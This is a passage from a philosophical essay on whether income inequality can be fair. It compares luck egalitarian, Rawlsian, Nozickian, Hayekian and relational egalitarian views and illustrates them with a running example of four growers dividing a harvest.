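Brown finds a different problem in the rules for claims. Suppose Jane and John both insure for an income at the thirtieth percentile, just enough to live decently. Jane turns out to be able to earn at the eightieth percentile and John at the thirtieth. Jane can take a less well-paid job she prefers, or go part-time, and still live decently. If John does the same, he falls below that standard and receives no payout, because he could have earned the insured amount. The same choice harms John far more than Jane because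 she is more talented.

The Wilson Quarterly's *Is Good Luck Unfair?* reports that Dworkin denied being a luck egalitarian in an exchange with Scheffler. His scheme fits the label only loosely, since it leaves in place any inequality that people would not have paid to insure against.

### Opportunity for welfare and access to advantage

Cohen and the American philosopher Richard Arneson developed Dworkin's concern with choice into a more thoroughly egalitarian view. In *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, Arneson (1989) argues that Dworkin confused the question of whether to equalise outcomes or opportunities with the question of whether to measure them in resources or welfare. Louis's expensive tastes are a problem for equal welfare but not for equal opportunity for welfare, since he had the same chance of a satisfying life as everyone else before he took them up.

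Arneson understands welfare as the satisfaction of the preferences people would have, for their own good, after ideal reflection. He imagines each person entering adulthood with a decision tree of every life they might lead. Opportunities are equal when the best path on each tree offers the same expected welfare, as does the second-best, and so on. People also differ in how well they can find a good path and keep to it, so Arneson requires an adjustment for that. If a prudent choice involves a calculation that one person finds easy and another can't do, the second person needs extra help. Even some of the willpower behind Cleo's forty hours may then count as a talent. The economist John Roemer has proposed a method for dealing with this complication.

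On this theory, high talent is neither an advantage nor a disadvantage. Arneson agrees with Dworkin that Ana should not have to buy back her own time, but he thinks her talent should not give her better prospects than Ben has.

In 1989, Arneson wrote that when opportunities are equal, any remaining inequality is within people's control. In a 1995 postscript, he calls this "obviously false," because lightning may strike one of two people who had identical prospects and made equally prudent choices. He also discusses Brian Barry's example of a very unequal society in which nurses secretly switch babies at random. Every baby has the same prospects until the switch, but Arneson still finds the society far from just. The example raises a doubt about Dworkin's claim that it is enough for people to face risk on equal terms. Dworkin could answer that people would have insured against landing in a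 poor family, but then much depends on how much insurance they would have bought.

Cohen disagrees with Dworkin mainly about where to draw the line between what people are and are not responsible for. Dworkin draws it between preferences and resources. In *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, Cohen (1989) objects that this penalises people for expensive tastes they couldn't help having, and he draws the line between choice and luck instead. He also thinks Arneson's measure is too narrow. Tiny Tim, the disabled boy in *A Christmas Carol*, is so cheerful that he may have excellent opportunities for welfare, but egalitarians will still want him to have a wheelchair. Cohen therefore proposes equal access to advantage, where advantage includes welfare and resources.

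He also argues that egalitarians should care about choice because they want to eliminate the influence of exploitation as well as brute luck. He contrasts a patient who needs money for kidney dialysis with a shopper who buys food at Fortnum's, an expensive London store, because he can't be bothered to walk to the market. Both need extra resources to be as well off as other people. But if the others pay for the shopper's avoidable waste, he is exploiting them. The same reasoning applies to the equal split of the harvest, under which Cleo works twice as long as Ana and Dev and still gives up 50 of the baskets she picked. On this argument, equality itself requires her larger share.

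### Choice and control

Luck egalitarians need a test for when someone is responsible for a result. On the choice test, a result is not brute luck for someone if their voluntary choice led to it in the right way. The control test requires that they controlled whether it happened. The two tests usually give the same answer, but Brouwer and Kloeg describe a case where they differ. Bert rides his motorcycle recklessly and has an accident, but he would have had the same accident if he had ridden carefully. He should bear the cost of his injuries on the choice test, because he chose to ride recklessly, but not on the control test, because his recklessness made no difference.

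Suppose Cleo decides to stay for another twenty hours, unaware that a flood has closed the road and she would have had to stay and pick anyway. Under the choice test, she keeps the gains from her decision, while under the control test they count as luck. The control test seems better in Bert's case, since a careful rider in his place would have suffered the same injuries and it is hard to see why only the careful one should get help. But the choice test seems better in Cleo's, because she willingly did the work. Perhaps neither test covers everything we care about when we hold people responsible.

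Another worry is that nobody is responsible for anything. Arneson accepts that if hard determinism is true, so that prior causes settle every choice and leave no room for responsibility, equal opportunity for welfare becomes equal welfare. Cohen also leaves the question of whether people are responsible to the philosophy of free will. Dworkin thinks we can decide what is just without settling that question. According to Knight, Dworkin relies on the distinction between choice and circumstance that people already use in their own lives, and thinks they would keep using it even if a philosopher persuaded them that it was an illusion.

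### The abandoned driver

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson introduced the term "luck egalitarianism" in 1999 to attack the view. In her best-known example, an uninsured driver makes an illegal turn and causes a crash. The ambulance crew learn that he is at fault and uninsured, so they leave him to die by the road. If justice lets people bear the full consequences of their choices, he seems to have no complaint. Anderson also describes people who care for children or sick relatives and so earn little or nothing. If that is their choice, luck egalitarians seem to have no reason to relieve their poverty.

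The example of carers is easier to answer than that of the driver. Knight reports several replies that a sexist division of labour gives women worse options to begin with, so their low incomes are not simply chosen. The driver, however, may have had perfectly good options. A few luck egalitarians accept that leaving him there would not be unfair, but most want to avoid that conclusion.

One reply is pluralism, the view that fairness is only one value among several. This fits Cohen's and Arneson's original views. Cohen says people should be as equal as possible within the limits other values impose, and Arneson's postscript says equality should sometimes give way to other values. They can therefore say that humanity requires the crew to treat the driver, even if fairness does not.

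Another reply is to guarantee everyone a minimum, whatever they have done. Critics suspect that this abandons the core of luck egalitarianism, because choice no longer matters where the stakes are highest. Kok-Chor Tan answers that principles of distributive justice apply only above the minimum, so they don't conflict with the duty to rescue the driver. Shlomi Segall argues that luck egalitarians object to unchosen inequalities but never to equality, so they can restore the driver to everyone else's level without injustice. Segall's argument permits the rescue but doesn't obviously require it.

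Knight proposes neutralising option luck as well as brute luck, a position known as all-luck egalitarianism. On this view, people are due the expected results of their choices rather than the actual ones. If two people make the same bet and only one wins, the difference between them is luck, so the winner should compensate the loser. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets*, similarly argues that people should never be held responsible for being lucky or unlucky.

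This makes a great difference to the driver. Suppose a thousand uninsured drivers make the same illegal turn, one of them crashes, and his treatment costs £50,000. The expected cost of each turn is £50, so every driver, including the injured man, owes £50 towards his treatment. This seems much fairer than leaving him to pay the full amount while 999 others who took the same risk pay nothing. Sharing losses in this way does remove the point of gambling for people who enjoy it, and Dworkin would say that the possibility of losing was part of the life they chose. But this objection has little force in the driver's case, because few people make illegal turns for the enjoyment of risk.

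All-luck egalitarianism still doesn't protect people from the results they could expect from their choices, even when those results are ruinous. A healthy grower who refuses to pick at all can expect no baskets and gets none. If the others still ought to feed him, the reason must be something other than the unfairness of luck.

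## Views on which inequality can be fair without being deserved

Luck egalitarians would give every grower 14 baskets for each hour of work, assuming a harvest of 1,400. But suppose the growers agree on equal hourly pay before they start, and Ana and Dev, who gain little from picking fast, slow down to Ben's pace of 10 baskets an hour. The harvest falls to 1,000 baskets, or 10 for each hour of work, and Ben gets 200 instead of 280. If the growers promise Ana and Dev 310 baskets each for picking at full speed, the harvest returns to 1,400. That leaves 780 baskets for the 60 hours that Ben and Cleo work, so Ben gets 260 and Cleo gets 520.

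Ana and Dev now have 50 more baskets than Ben for the same hours of work, and nobody has shown that they deserve the extra baskets. But Ben has 60 more baskets than he would have without the premium.

### The difference principle

Rawls's difference principle can allow an inequality that no one deserves, because the only test is how the inequality affects the worst off. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) gives the example of entrepreneurs, whose better prospects might encourage them to innovate and so raise the incomes of unskilled labourers. He says something like this must be true for the inequality to be just, but doesn't try to establish that it is. He also gives priority to equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, so a society can't give up either for higher incomes.

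He intends the principle for a society's main institutions, not for small groups of workers, but the growers can still illustrate how it works.

| Arrangement | Ana and Dev, each | Ben | Cleo | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal hourly pay, Ana and Dev slow down | 200 | 200 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Premium of 310 baskets | 310 | 260 | 520 | 1,400 |
| Premium of 350 baskets | 350 | 233 | 467 | 1,400 |
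| Each keeps what they picked | 400 | 200 | 400 | 1,400 |

Unequal pay can be unjust even if Ben gains from it. If Ana and Dev would pick at full speed for 310 baskets, paying them 350 is unjust because paying them less would leave Ben with more. Paying them 310 is just if no other scheme would leave him with more. An equal split would not, for example, if it led Cleo to go home after twenty hours and Ana and Dev to slow down, because the four would then have only 800 baskets to share.

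Cleo's case shows how far the principle is from luck egalitarianism. If we measure how well off people are only by their baskets, her extra hours give her no direct claim to a larger share. If she were willing to stay for 500 baskets, the principle would require the other 20 to go to Ben. She keeps them only if taking them away would lead her to work less.

Rawls argues that a society can't maximise the prospects of both its more and its less fortunate members, so it must choose, and that it should give priority to the less fortunate. Nature and upbringing have already given the more fortunate advantages that he thinks nobody deserves, so a society that values further gains to them for their own sake favours them twice. The more fortunate also depend on everyone else's cooperation, which they can expect only on reasonable terms.

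This is a good reason not to put Ana first, but it doesn't quite show that Ben should have absolute priority. We might give some weight to another basket for Ana simply because it would make her life better, without thinking she has earned it. Rawls acknowledges in his preface that the case for the difference principle is less evident than the case for equal liberties.

### Legitimate expectations

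Once Ana has picked at full speed on the promise of 310 baskets, the growers owe her 310. Rawls calls this kind of claim a legitimate expectation. People who have done what fair rules encouraged are entitled to what those rules promised, and changing the terms afterwards would be unjust. But Ana has no such claim while the growers are still deciding on the rules, so she can't use it to argue for the premium.

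Rawls denies that the rules should aim to reward moral worth. A singer whose voice deteriorates, or whose style goes out of fashion, will earn less without becoming a worse person. He also imagines a society where everyone has an equally strong sense of justice, and so equal moral worth. People there could still have unequal incomes, because pay has to cover the costs of training and attract workers to where others need them. He compares designing an economy to reward virtue with setting up private property to punish thieves. We can't identify a thief until we know who owns what, and he thinks we likewise need principles of justice before we can say what makes someone a just person.

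Most modern desertists can accept this, since they think people deserve income for their contributions, not their virtue. Rawls replies to them separately that what a worker adds to output depends on how many others offer the same skill and on what customers happen to want. He concludes that paying people for their contributions is fair only if the conditions behind the market are fair too.

He does recognise a kind of desert that has nothing to do with virtue. We sometimes say that the losing team deserved to win because it played better, even though the winners are entitled to the trophy. A desertist might say the same of a worker whom the market has underpaid. But this analogy has the same difficulty as Mulligan's comparison of income with flutes, because it is much less clear what an economy is for than what a game is meant to test.

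### Cohen on holding out for more

Ben does better with the premium than without it, but he would do better still, getting 280 baskets, if Ana and Dev picked at full speed for the same hourly pay as everyone else. Cohen (1991) bases his objection to Rawls on this possibility in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*.

Cohen's main example is the British government's decision in 1988 to cut the top rate of income tax from 60 to 40 percent. Its defenders said that talented people would work harder at the lower rate, which would benefit the poor. Cohen accepts this for the sake of argument, but asks whether the rich could use it to justify themselves to the poor. He compares them to a kidnapper who tells a child's parents that children should be with their parents, that he won't return theirs unless they pay, and that they should therefore pay. The parents may well have good reason to pay.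 But the kidnapper can't justify his demand this way, because he himself makes it true that they won't get the child back otherwise. Similarly, if Ana justifies the premium to Ben by saying that she will slow down without it, he can ask her why she would slow down.

Ana would have a good answer if fast picking were unusually exhausting. Cohen does not object to extra pay for special burdens, which he regards, much as Mulligan does, as a way of making people more equal. But in the harvest, an hour of picking at full speed is no harder for Ana than an hour of ordinary picking is for Ben.

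One objection to the comparison with kidnapping is that Ana has a right to work slowly, whereas a kidnapper has no right to keep the child. Cohen accepts that there are major differences, and he isn't proposing to force anyone to work. He asks how people would use their freedom if they sincerely accepted the difference principle. Suppose a doctor could earn £40,000 a year, but about £15,000 would cover what the doctor needs to do the job and compensate for its special burdens. Cohen argues that a doctor who really believes inequalities are unjust when they harm the worst off should take £15,000 and leave the other £25,000 for socially useful purposes.

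He therefore distinguishes two readings of the principle. The lax reading allows any inequality that the worst off need, given that talented people will hold out for higher pay. The strict reading allows only what the worst off would need whatever talented people chose to do. On the strict reading, Ana's premium is unjust.

Rawls would probably not accept the strict reading. He assumes that people in a just society may pursue their own interests as long as their sense of justice regulates that pursuit, and he values the free choice of occupation. So one reply to Cohen is that citizens do their part by supporting fair rules and paying their taxes, and may then take the best job on offer.

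Cohen answers that Rawls expects more of citizens than this. Rawls says citizens act from the principles of justice in their daily lives, and he compares the difference principle to fraternity within a family, whose members don't want to gain unless the others gain too. Cohen imagines two brothers in New York whose levels of benefit are 6 and 5. If they moved to Chicago, the levels would be 10 and 6, and in Boston they would be 8 and 7. Either move would help the worse-off brother, but Cohen thinks the better-off brother would show rather little fraternity if he proposed Chicago, since the worse-off brother would do better in Boston.

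But even a devoted brother may give some extra weight to his own life. Cohen accepts that everyone has a right to pursue their own interests to a reasonable extent, but he replies that this right is too modest to justify luxury for some while others are in need. He adds that a reasonable compromise between self-interest and the claims of the worst off would not generally match what the lax principle allows. Both points seem right, but they make his objection less damaging in Ana's case. She wants 310 baskets instead of 280, and if she may favour herself at all, perhaps she may do so by 30 baskets. The objection is more convincing against the doctor's extra £25,000.

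Cohen would still pay the premium if Ana and Dev refused to work at full speed without it. Withholding it would only hurt Ben, and the inequality may be "the best injustice we can get." Cohen and Rawls could vote for the same scheme. But Cohen would think that Ben still had a complaint about Ana and Dev's behavior, and that changing the pay scheme wouldn't resolve it.

### Nozick on free exchange

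The American philosopher Robert Nozick rejects the growers' assumption that the harvest is a common stock they must decide how to divide. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argues that things come into the world already belonging to people. Under his entitlement theory, a holding is just if its owner justly acquired something that nobody owned, or received it in a voluntary transfer from someone entitled to it. Where people have stolen or cheated, a principle of rectification applies. If anyone was free to pick from the trees, Ana owns her 400 baskets and Ben owns his 200, whether or not they deserve them. People can likewise be entitled to gifts and gambling winnings.

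Nozick's best-known argument is about the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. The argument starts from whatever distribution the reader thinks is just. A million people then come to see Chamberlain play, and each puts 25 cents of the ticket price in a box for him, so he ends the season with $250,000, more than anyone else has. If the money was theirs, it seems they were free to give it to him, and people who stayed at home still have everything they had before. Nozick concludes that the new distribution is also just, and that a state could preserve the original pattern only by continually interfering with what people do.

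The growers can upset an equal split in the same way. If Ben, Cleo and Dev each pay Ana 20 of their 350 baskets to sing in the evenings, she has 410 and they each have 330. It would be strange to tell her that justice requires her to give the baskets back.

But the example doesn't show that she must be free to keep all 60 baskets. Suppose the growers had agreed that a tenth of any later earnings would go to whoever had least. Her listeners would have known about the rule when they paid her, and she would be entitled to 54 baskets. Nozick says in a note that people who favour such background rules might accept his example, but he insists that the rules need a justification. That is reasonable, but Rawls offers a justification. The Chamberlain case shows that free exchange will upset an equal distribution, but not that taxing the result is unjust.

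Another objection, from desertists, is that Nozick's theory permits a class of idle owners. Suppose Dev inherits the orchard and lets the others pick in return for half of what they gather. He picks nothing and receives 500 baskets, while Ana and Cleo keep 200 each and Ben keeps 100. Mulligan would say that this income doesn't reflect Dev's own contribution, as he says of the heir to $10 million. But if Dev's parents acquired the orchard justly and chose to leave it to him, under Nozick's theory nobody else has a claim to any of his baskets.

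Nozick could reply that the parents were free to spend their money on themselves, so it would be odd to forbid them to spend it on their son. He objects that principles that require a fixed pattern of shares leave too little room for giving, even within families. He can also say that Dev has no right to the orchard if his family stole it. This limits how far the theory can justify existing fortunes, because many have a doubtful history and Nozick doesn't work out how to correct past injustices.

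The first reply is a good defence of the parents' freedom, but it doesn't fully answer the pickers. Chamberlain's fans could have kept their money and been no worse off than before. Ana, Ben and Cleo took no part in the gift, and if there are no other trees, they must pay Dev or pick nothing. The gift took none of their baskets, but it determined whose terms they must accept. Nozick recognises that a transfer can change other people's options, and here this change in options matters more than whether Dev is idle.

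### Hayek on merit and value

The Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Constitution of Liberty*, also defends markets without claiming that they reward the deserving. He distinguishes merit, the credit people earn through effort and self-denial, from value, which is what the result is worth to others. Buyers pay no more for a basket from Cleo than for one from Ana, though Cleo's took twice as long to fill, and Hayek thinks this is how it should be. He also mentions a pianist who said he would perform even if he had to pay to do so, which doesn't make his concerts any less valuable to listeners.

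Rewarding merit would require someone to judge how well each person had used their talents and opportunities, and Hayek thinks that nobody knows enough to do this. It would also give whoever made these judgments great power over how others live. Prices leave people free to decide whether a result is worth the effort. He adds that we should want useful things to be produced with the least possible sacrifice, and so with as little merit as possible.

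A desertist who cares about contribution could agree with much of this, since contribution is closer to what Hayek calls value, and might even conclude that markets give people what they deserve. But Nozick points out that people in a market society hold only part of what they have because they benefited others. They also receive gifts and inheritances.

Hayek argues in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* that what people receive in a market is neither just nor unjust. He holds that justice applies only to what people deliberately do, and nobody decided what each person would receive. In his view, calling the result unjust treats society as if it were a person handing out shares.

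Rawls agrees that the natural distribution of talent is neither just nor unjust, but he thinks that institutions can respond to it justly or unjustly, and that people can change their institutions. Even if nobody decided that Ben should get 200 baskets, legislators decide what to tax and who may inherit, and they can often foresee which groups will gain. Hayek says that people kept market institutions because these improved the prospects of "all or most." If that is a reason for having them, it is fair to ask about anyone whose prospects they don't improve. Hayek favours public provision for the weak and for victims of disaster, though he denies that being poorer than one's neighbours gives anyone a claim to their wealth.

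Telling people that success often has little to do with merit may be bad for markets. If they tolerate high incomes because they believe the rich have earned them, they may stop doing so. Nozick considers whether people would accept for long a distribution that follows no pattern. He answers that the way people acquired their holdings can make a society seem just, especially when its members understand the reasons for most exchanges and gifts.

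Hayek replies that it would be harder on the unsuccessful if everyone presumed that a low income proved a lack of merit, because they would have to bear their neighbours' contempt as well as their poverty. Ben can more easily live with 200 baskets if nobody takes them as a measure of his character. This is a good reason to be honest about markets, but it may not preserve support for them. Ben might feel better about himself and still vote for a tax on Ana, perhaps more readily now that her 400 baskets aren't presented as deserved.

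## The view that even deserved inequality can be wrong

Hayek worried that poor people would face contempt if everyone took income as a measure of merit. They might face it even if the measure were accurate. Suppose Ana fully deserves her 400 baskets and Ben deserves only his 200. Relational egalitarians hold that the gap may still be wrong if it lets Ana dominate Ben or makes him her social inferior.

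### Equality as a relation between people

The British philosopher Jonathan Wolff, in *Social Equality*, traces relational egalitarianism to the historian R. H. Tawney, whose book *Equality* appeared in 1931, before the view had its name. Tawney wrote that what is repulsive "is not that one man should earn more than others" but that whole classes are shut out of a civilisation others enjoy. He thought differences in earnings would matter little among people who shared an education and a way of life.

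Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, gave the view its best-known modern form. She criticizes luck egalitarianism for abandoning an uninsured driver injured in a crash he negligently caused, and proposes a theory she calls democratic equality instead. She points out that egalitarian movements have fought hierarchies in which people of higher rank could exclude, command or despise those below them. On her account, justice aims to end such oppression and create a community of equals, and differences in talent or virtue never justify oppressive relations. Samuel Scheffler's *What Is Egalitarianism?* (2003) similarly argues that the opposite of equality is oppression and inherited rank, not luck.

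Shares still matter to Anderson because people need resources to avoid oppression and function as equal citizens. They need food, medical care, education, a free choice of occupation, and the ability to appear in public without shame. She wants everyone to have access to enough of these things throughout their lives, which doesn't always require equal amounts. Citizens need equal numbers of votes, for example, but they don't all need doctorates in literature. In her view, able-bodied adults will usually have to work for their income.

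Suppose a grower needs 250 baskets to live as an equal among the others. Ben, who picked 200, then has a claim to a way of getting 50 more, even if Ana deserves every basket she has. But if 200 baskets are enough, Anderson may not object to Ana's 400. She writes that above a decent level, income inequalities "do not seem so troubling in themselves." How much inequality she would accept depends partly on how easily people can turn income into status or political influence.

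Anderson has another reason for narrowing pay gaps. She sees an economy's whole output as a joint product, to which low-paid workers contribute by freeing others for more productive work. Executives couldn't close so many deals if they had to answer their own telephones. This is a good reason to doubt that executives' contributions are as large as their salaries. But this argument is about whether they deserve their pay, and the more distinctive part of her theory applies even if they do.

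### Which objections survive when the gap is earned

Scanlon's separate objections to inequality let us test this claim. If everyone had a fair start and incomes reflected only skill and effort, one of these objections might no longer apply. People who produce something together seem to have equal claims to it, but Scanlon acknowledges that someone could think their claims are proportional to their contributions. If that is right, Ben can't object that his share of the harvest is too small, though he might still object to what Ana can do with hers.

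Suppose each grower needs 200 baskets a season to live. Ana sells her other 200 every season, and after ten seasons she has saved enough to buy the orchard from an owner who had let everyone pick for free. She now keeps half of whatever the others pick. Ben has to work 40 hours instead of 20 to keep the same 200 baskets, and if she turns him away, he has nothing. She earned all the money she paid for the orchard, but that doesn't make Ben any less dependent on her.

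Scanlon (2014) gives real examples of such control in *The 4 biggest reasons why inequality is bad for society*. Wealthy people may decide where and how others can work, and the owner of a newspaper or television channel can influence how people see their society. Nozick could reply that Ana bought the orchard fairly and that Ben is free to refuse her terms. Anderson answers that a free choice among bad options doesn't justify those options.

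The objection from control therefore still holds, but it applies to some earned fortunes much more than to others. Before Ana bought the orchard, she had twice Ben's income but no authority over him. A well-paid singer with no employees may have less power over other people than the owner of the only factory in a small town. So the objection is stronger against concentrated ownership of things other people need than against high pay as such.

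The objection that inequality gives the rich more political influence also applies when the inequality is deserved. Scanlon argues that politicians who depend on large contributions will respond more to wealthy donors, and a surgeon's donation is worth as much to a campaign as an heir's. People who have earned their money won't necessarily use their influence more wisely, since skill at surgery is little evidence of good judgment about housing or taxes. Citizens in a democracy are also entitled to an equal vote regardless of how good they are at their jobs.

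### The pride of winners and the humiliation of losers

Inequality can also damage people's sense of their own worth, and selection by merit may make this worse. Scanlon imagines a society that has ended discrimination and lets everyone compete on equal terms. Some people still fail to get the positions they want, but now because they lack the abilities. He thinks such selection can be fair and useful, but that it may leave some people without a secure belief in the value of their lives. People once called them inferior out of prejudice, and now fair procedures seem to confirm it. Reformers also fought discrimination by stressing the value of the careers that were closed to some people, so a life without such a career may seem even less worthwhile.

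The British sociologist Michael Young's satire *The Rise of the Meritocracy* (1958) has a narrator who, writing in 2034, admires a Britain that defines merit as intelligence plus effort and sorts people by testing them. The upper class no longer doubts that it deserves its position, and people at the bottom can no longer tell themselves that they never had a chance. They eventually revolt, and the narrator dies in the violence.

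Mulligan argues that people who lose a job to a better candidate have no grievance. Young's satire suggests that this may not console them, because they can't blame the employer as they could if the job had gone to the owner's nephew.

In *The Tyranny of Merit* (2020), the American philosopher Michael Sandel argues that successful people in a meritocracy come to see success as their own doing. They forget the luck and help behind it, and feel they owe little to those who have less. The unsuccessful hear that they have only themselves to blame. Sandel contrasts this with an aristocracy that is just as unequal, where poor people know they are poor because of the family they were born into and don't have to wonder whether they are at fault.

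Part of this argument is that the winners are wrong to take full credit for their success. If so, the problem is that they deserve less than they think, and a desertist can agree. Scanlon's version is harder for a desertist to answer, because nobody in his example is mistaken about who is better at what.

A desertist might say that the losers' low opinion of themselves is deserved too. Scanlon accepts that deserved feelings of this kind would not be objectionable. But Ben's slow picking shows only that he is slow at picking. It may justify giving him fewer baskets, and perhaps admiring his picking less, but thinking less of him as a person is an error, even if his speed was measured correctly. One could object to the error and leave the rewards alone. That is reasonable if people can easily separate someone's rewards from their worth as a person, but if large rewards predictably encourage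 contempt, that contempt is a reason against the rewards.

Some evidence links belief in meritocracy to blaming less educated people. The social psychologist Toon Kuppens and colleagues report seven studies in *Educationism and the irony of meritocracy* (2018). Highly educated participants had more negative attitudes towards less educated people than towards highly educated ones, while less educated participants showed no such preference for their own group. Participants also saw less educated people as more responsible and more to blame for their situation than poor or working-class people. Those who believed more strongly in meritocracy tended to assign more blame. This correlation fits Sandel's account, but it doesn't show that believing in meritocracy makes people harsher, since harsh people may instead find meritocracy appealing. The studies also measured attitudes, which may differ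 from how people treat one another.

Scanlon suggests that people would mind failure less if society valued good character and devotion to family and friends above professional success. But people differ in these virtues too, so a society that ranked people by them might be an even crueller meritocracy. He also considers having many kinds of distinction, such as being the best musician in the village, with none counting as the measure of a successful life. That would probably help, but some people might still not be good at anything their neighbours admire. Wolff (2018), in *Why Does Inequality Matter?*, a review of Scanlon's book of that name, reports that the problem still bothers Scanlon. A society needs people to develop useful talents, and it is hard to encourage this without lowering the status of people who have no such talents.

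### Having to prove a lack of talent

Helping the unsuccessful can also humiliate them. In *Fairness, Respect, and the Egalitarian Ethos*, Wolff (1998) calls this the problem of shameful revelation. If the state helps people who can't find work but not people who won't work, applicants have to show which they are. In his later lecture, Wolff recalls noticing that luck egalitarianism seemed to agree with Margaret Thatcher's government, which made unemployed people show that they were willing to work. When jobs are plentiful, a policy meant to promote equality requires someone who has tried and failed to get one to convince an official that he has nothing to offer an employer.

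*What's So Shameful About Shameful Revelations?* replies that nobody would feel this shame in an ideal egalitarian society, because its members would not judge people by their marketable talents. Admitting to being a slow picker would then be like admitting to being short. This may be true of an ideal society, but it does little for someone applying for benefits in a society that does judge people by what they can earn.

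Wolff's objection is more damaging to some schemes than to others. Under Dworkin's insurance, Ben's payment depends on how much he is able to pick, so he has to show that he can't pick faster. If the growers divide the harvest by hours, he gets 280 baskets without anyone asking about his talent. Rawls's difference principle also doesn't require him to explain why he is worst off. The objection is therefore a reason to avoid tests of ability where possible, even if that makes the scheme less accurate, but not to leave Ben with 200 baskets. It also applies to desertists if they want to help the unlucky poor but not the lazy poor, because they would need to tell the two apart.

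### How earned advantages become unearned ones

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone had a fair start. A fair start is hard to maintain for more than one generation, because parents spend what they have earned on their children. Dev's parents may have paid for his training with money they earned by picking fast themselves. If so, they deserved the money and spent it in a way most people would admire, but it still gave Dev an advantage he hadn't earned.

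In *Equality of Opportunity*, Scanlon starts from Rawls's principle that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever their family's position. He calls this principle an egalitarian Trojan horse because many people who reject equal outcomes accept it, yet achieving it would require much more equal outcomes than almost any existing society has. Without greater equality, the state would have to either give every child an education as good as the richest parents can buy, which would be very difficult, or stop those parents from buying it, which Scanlon considers unacceptable.

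Scanlon suggests that it may be possible to avoid choosing between equalising schooling and restricting parents. If employers and universities could distinguish promise from expensive preparation, it would be enough to give every child a good education, even if some had a better one. Scanlon says that when he reads applications for graduate study, he can often tell that a candidate who knows less philosophy is the more promising philosopher. But promise may be unusually easy to spot when an experienced professor reads a philosophy essay. An employer who timed Dev and Ben would learn only that Dev was faster. Scanlon allows that selectors may not always be able to make the distinction, and in that case we would still have to choose.

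Desertists have an obvious remedy, the heavy inheritance tax that Mulligan proposes. Some defenders of free markets also support limits on inherited wealth. Scanlon cites the American economist James Buchanan, who argued that when there is "only one game in town," everyone must have a fair chance of playing it. Hayek disagreed because he saw no more reason to object to inheriting wealth than to inheriting good genes.

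An inheritance tax would stop Ana from leaving the orchard to her daughter, but not from spending 200 baskets on training that raises her daughter's harvest from 200 baskets a season to 400. The extra harvest covers the cost in one season, and the daughter keeps the benefit for life. Good public schools would reduce this advantage. If they can't remove it, and if unequal opportunity weakens desert, as Mulligan holds, large deserved gaps among parents can make their children's rewards less deserved. Desertists would then have a reason within their own view to limit even deserved incomes.

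### Limiting what money can buy

Many of these harms depend on what people can do with money, so it may be better to restrict its uses than to restrict earnings. The American philosopher Michael Walzer argues in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that different goods should go to people on different grounds, and that wealth should not buy power or medical care. Ana could then be rich without having more political influence than Ben. Scanlon agrees that public funding of election campaigns and good public education could prevent some of the effects he objects to without reducing inequality, however difficult this would be in practice. Anderson also finds large differences in income more acceptable when money can't buy status or influence.

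This reply is strong where the barriers work, but they have to withstand attempts to remove them by people rich enough to gain from doing so. Wolff reports Scanlon's observation that once unequal wealth affects politics, the problem becomes harder to address. A society might therefore need to limit large fortunes to keep the barriers in place. How large a fortune it could safely allow is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on its courts, press and election laws. Such barriers also do less to prevent contempt, since people can look down on Ben whether or not Ana buys anything.

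A deeper difficulty is that equal standing doesn't determine who should get what. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* points out that equal moral worth does not by itself rule out large inequalities of income, whether deserved or not. Suppose each of the four growers needs 250 baskets to live as an equal, and nobody can use extra baskets to control anyone else. After each has received 250, 400 are left. The growers could share these equally, divide them in proportion to what each picked, or give them all to Cleo for her longer hours.

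Anderson would want the growers to choose a principle they could justify to one another. That rules out giving the 400 baskets to whoever has the grandest family, but Cleo can still point to her hours and Ana to her baskets. Relational egalitarianism can explain why Ben must have his 250 baskets and why nobody may use the rest to rule over him, but it gives the growers no obvious way to choose between Cleo's claim and Ana's. They need desert or some other principle to divide what is left.

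## Whether unearned talent undermines desert

Even when every grower has enough to live as an equal, Ana can claim a larger share of what is left because she picked more than Ben. But she picked more because of a talent she did nothing to earn. Rawls thought this kind of luck defeats appeals to desert, and his short discussion of it is probably a major reason so many later philosophers have left desert out of their theories of justice.

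### Rawls's argument

Rawls takes up the matter in *A Theory of Justice* while answering an objection. Someone might say that better-off people deserve the larger gains they could make under other rules, whether or not those gains help anybody else. Rawls replies that we don't deserve our inborn abilities any more than we deserve the family we start life in. He doubts that hard work changes this, because the character that leads people to develop their abilities depends "in good part" on fortunate circumstances in early life "for which we can claim no credit." In steps, the argument runs:

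1. Nobody deserves their inborn talents or their family's position.
2. The character that enables people to develop their talents depends largely on a fortunate upbringing, for which they can claim no credit.
3. People who earn more through skill and effort do so because of their talents, upbringing and character.
4. So they don't deserve to earn more.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the first three steps. Nobody deserves to have been born with hands, and picking fruit takes hands, but few people would infer that no grower deserves any fruit. The argument needs a further premise about whatever makes a person deserving. The premise might be that the person must deserve it too, or only that they must be responsible for it, but Rawls states neither.

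Rawls may not need one that strong, because he concludes only that gifted people have no right to rules that let them gain without benefiting others. Crooked Timber's *Rawls against desert* (2004) suggests that he neither affirms nor denies that self-made people deserve what they earned, when that judgment comes from someone's wider moral outlook. Jacob Levy, commenting on the post, objected that Rawls's argument is older than the distinction this reading relies on. Whatever Rawls intended, many readers have drawn from him the stronger conclusion that nobody deserves to gain from talent, which is the one that threatens Ana's claim.

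Even the stronger conclusion wouldn't show that the growers should have equal shares. It would remove one defence of Ana's larger share, but leave open whether she needs one. Nozick looked for an argument from undeserved talent to a duty to cancel its effects. One candidate relied on the assumption that holdings should be equal unless there is a moral reason for a difference, and he saw no general reason to believe that. For example, someone who goes to one cinema rather than the one next door doesn't have to justify treating the owners differently. The assumption is more plausible for the growers, who have one harvest and no agreement about it, than for people spending their own money.

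### Deserving all the way down

In his 1977 article "On Deserving to Deserve," Alan Zaitchik attacked the idea that people deserve a reward only if they deserve whatever made them deserving. He argued that it implies nobody deserves anything. Cleo seems to deserve extra baskets for her extra hours. On this idea, she must also deserve whatever made her work those hours, such as her perseverance. If she deserves her perseverance because she practised it as a child, she must also deserve whatever made her practise. Cleo hasn't always existed, so the chain ends at something she did nothing to deserve, which means she doesn't deserve the baskets. The same reasoning applies to everyone.

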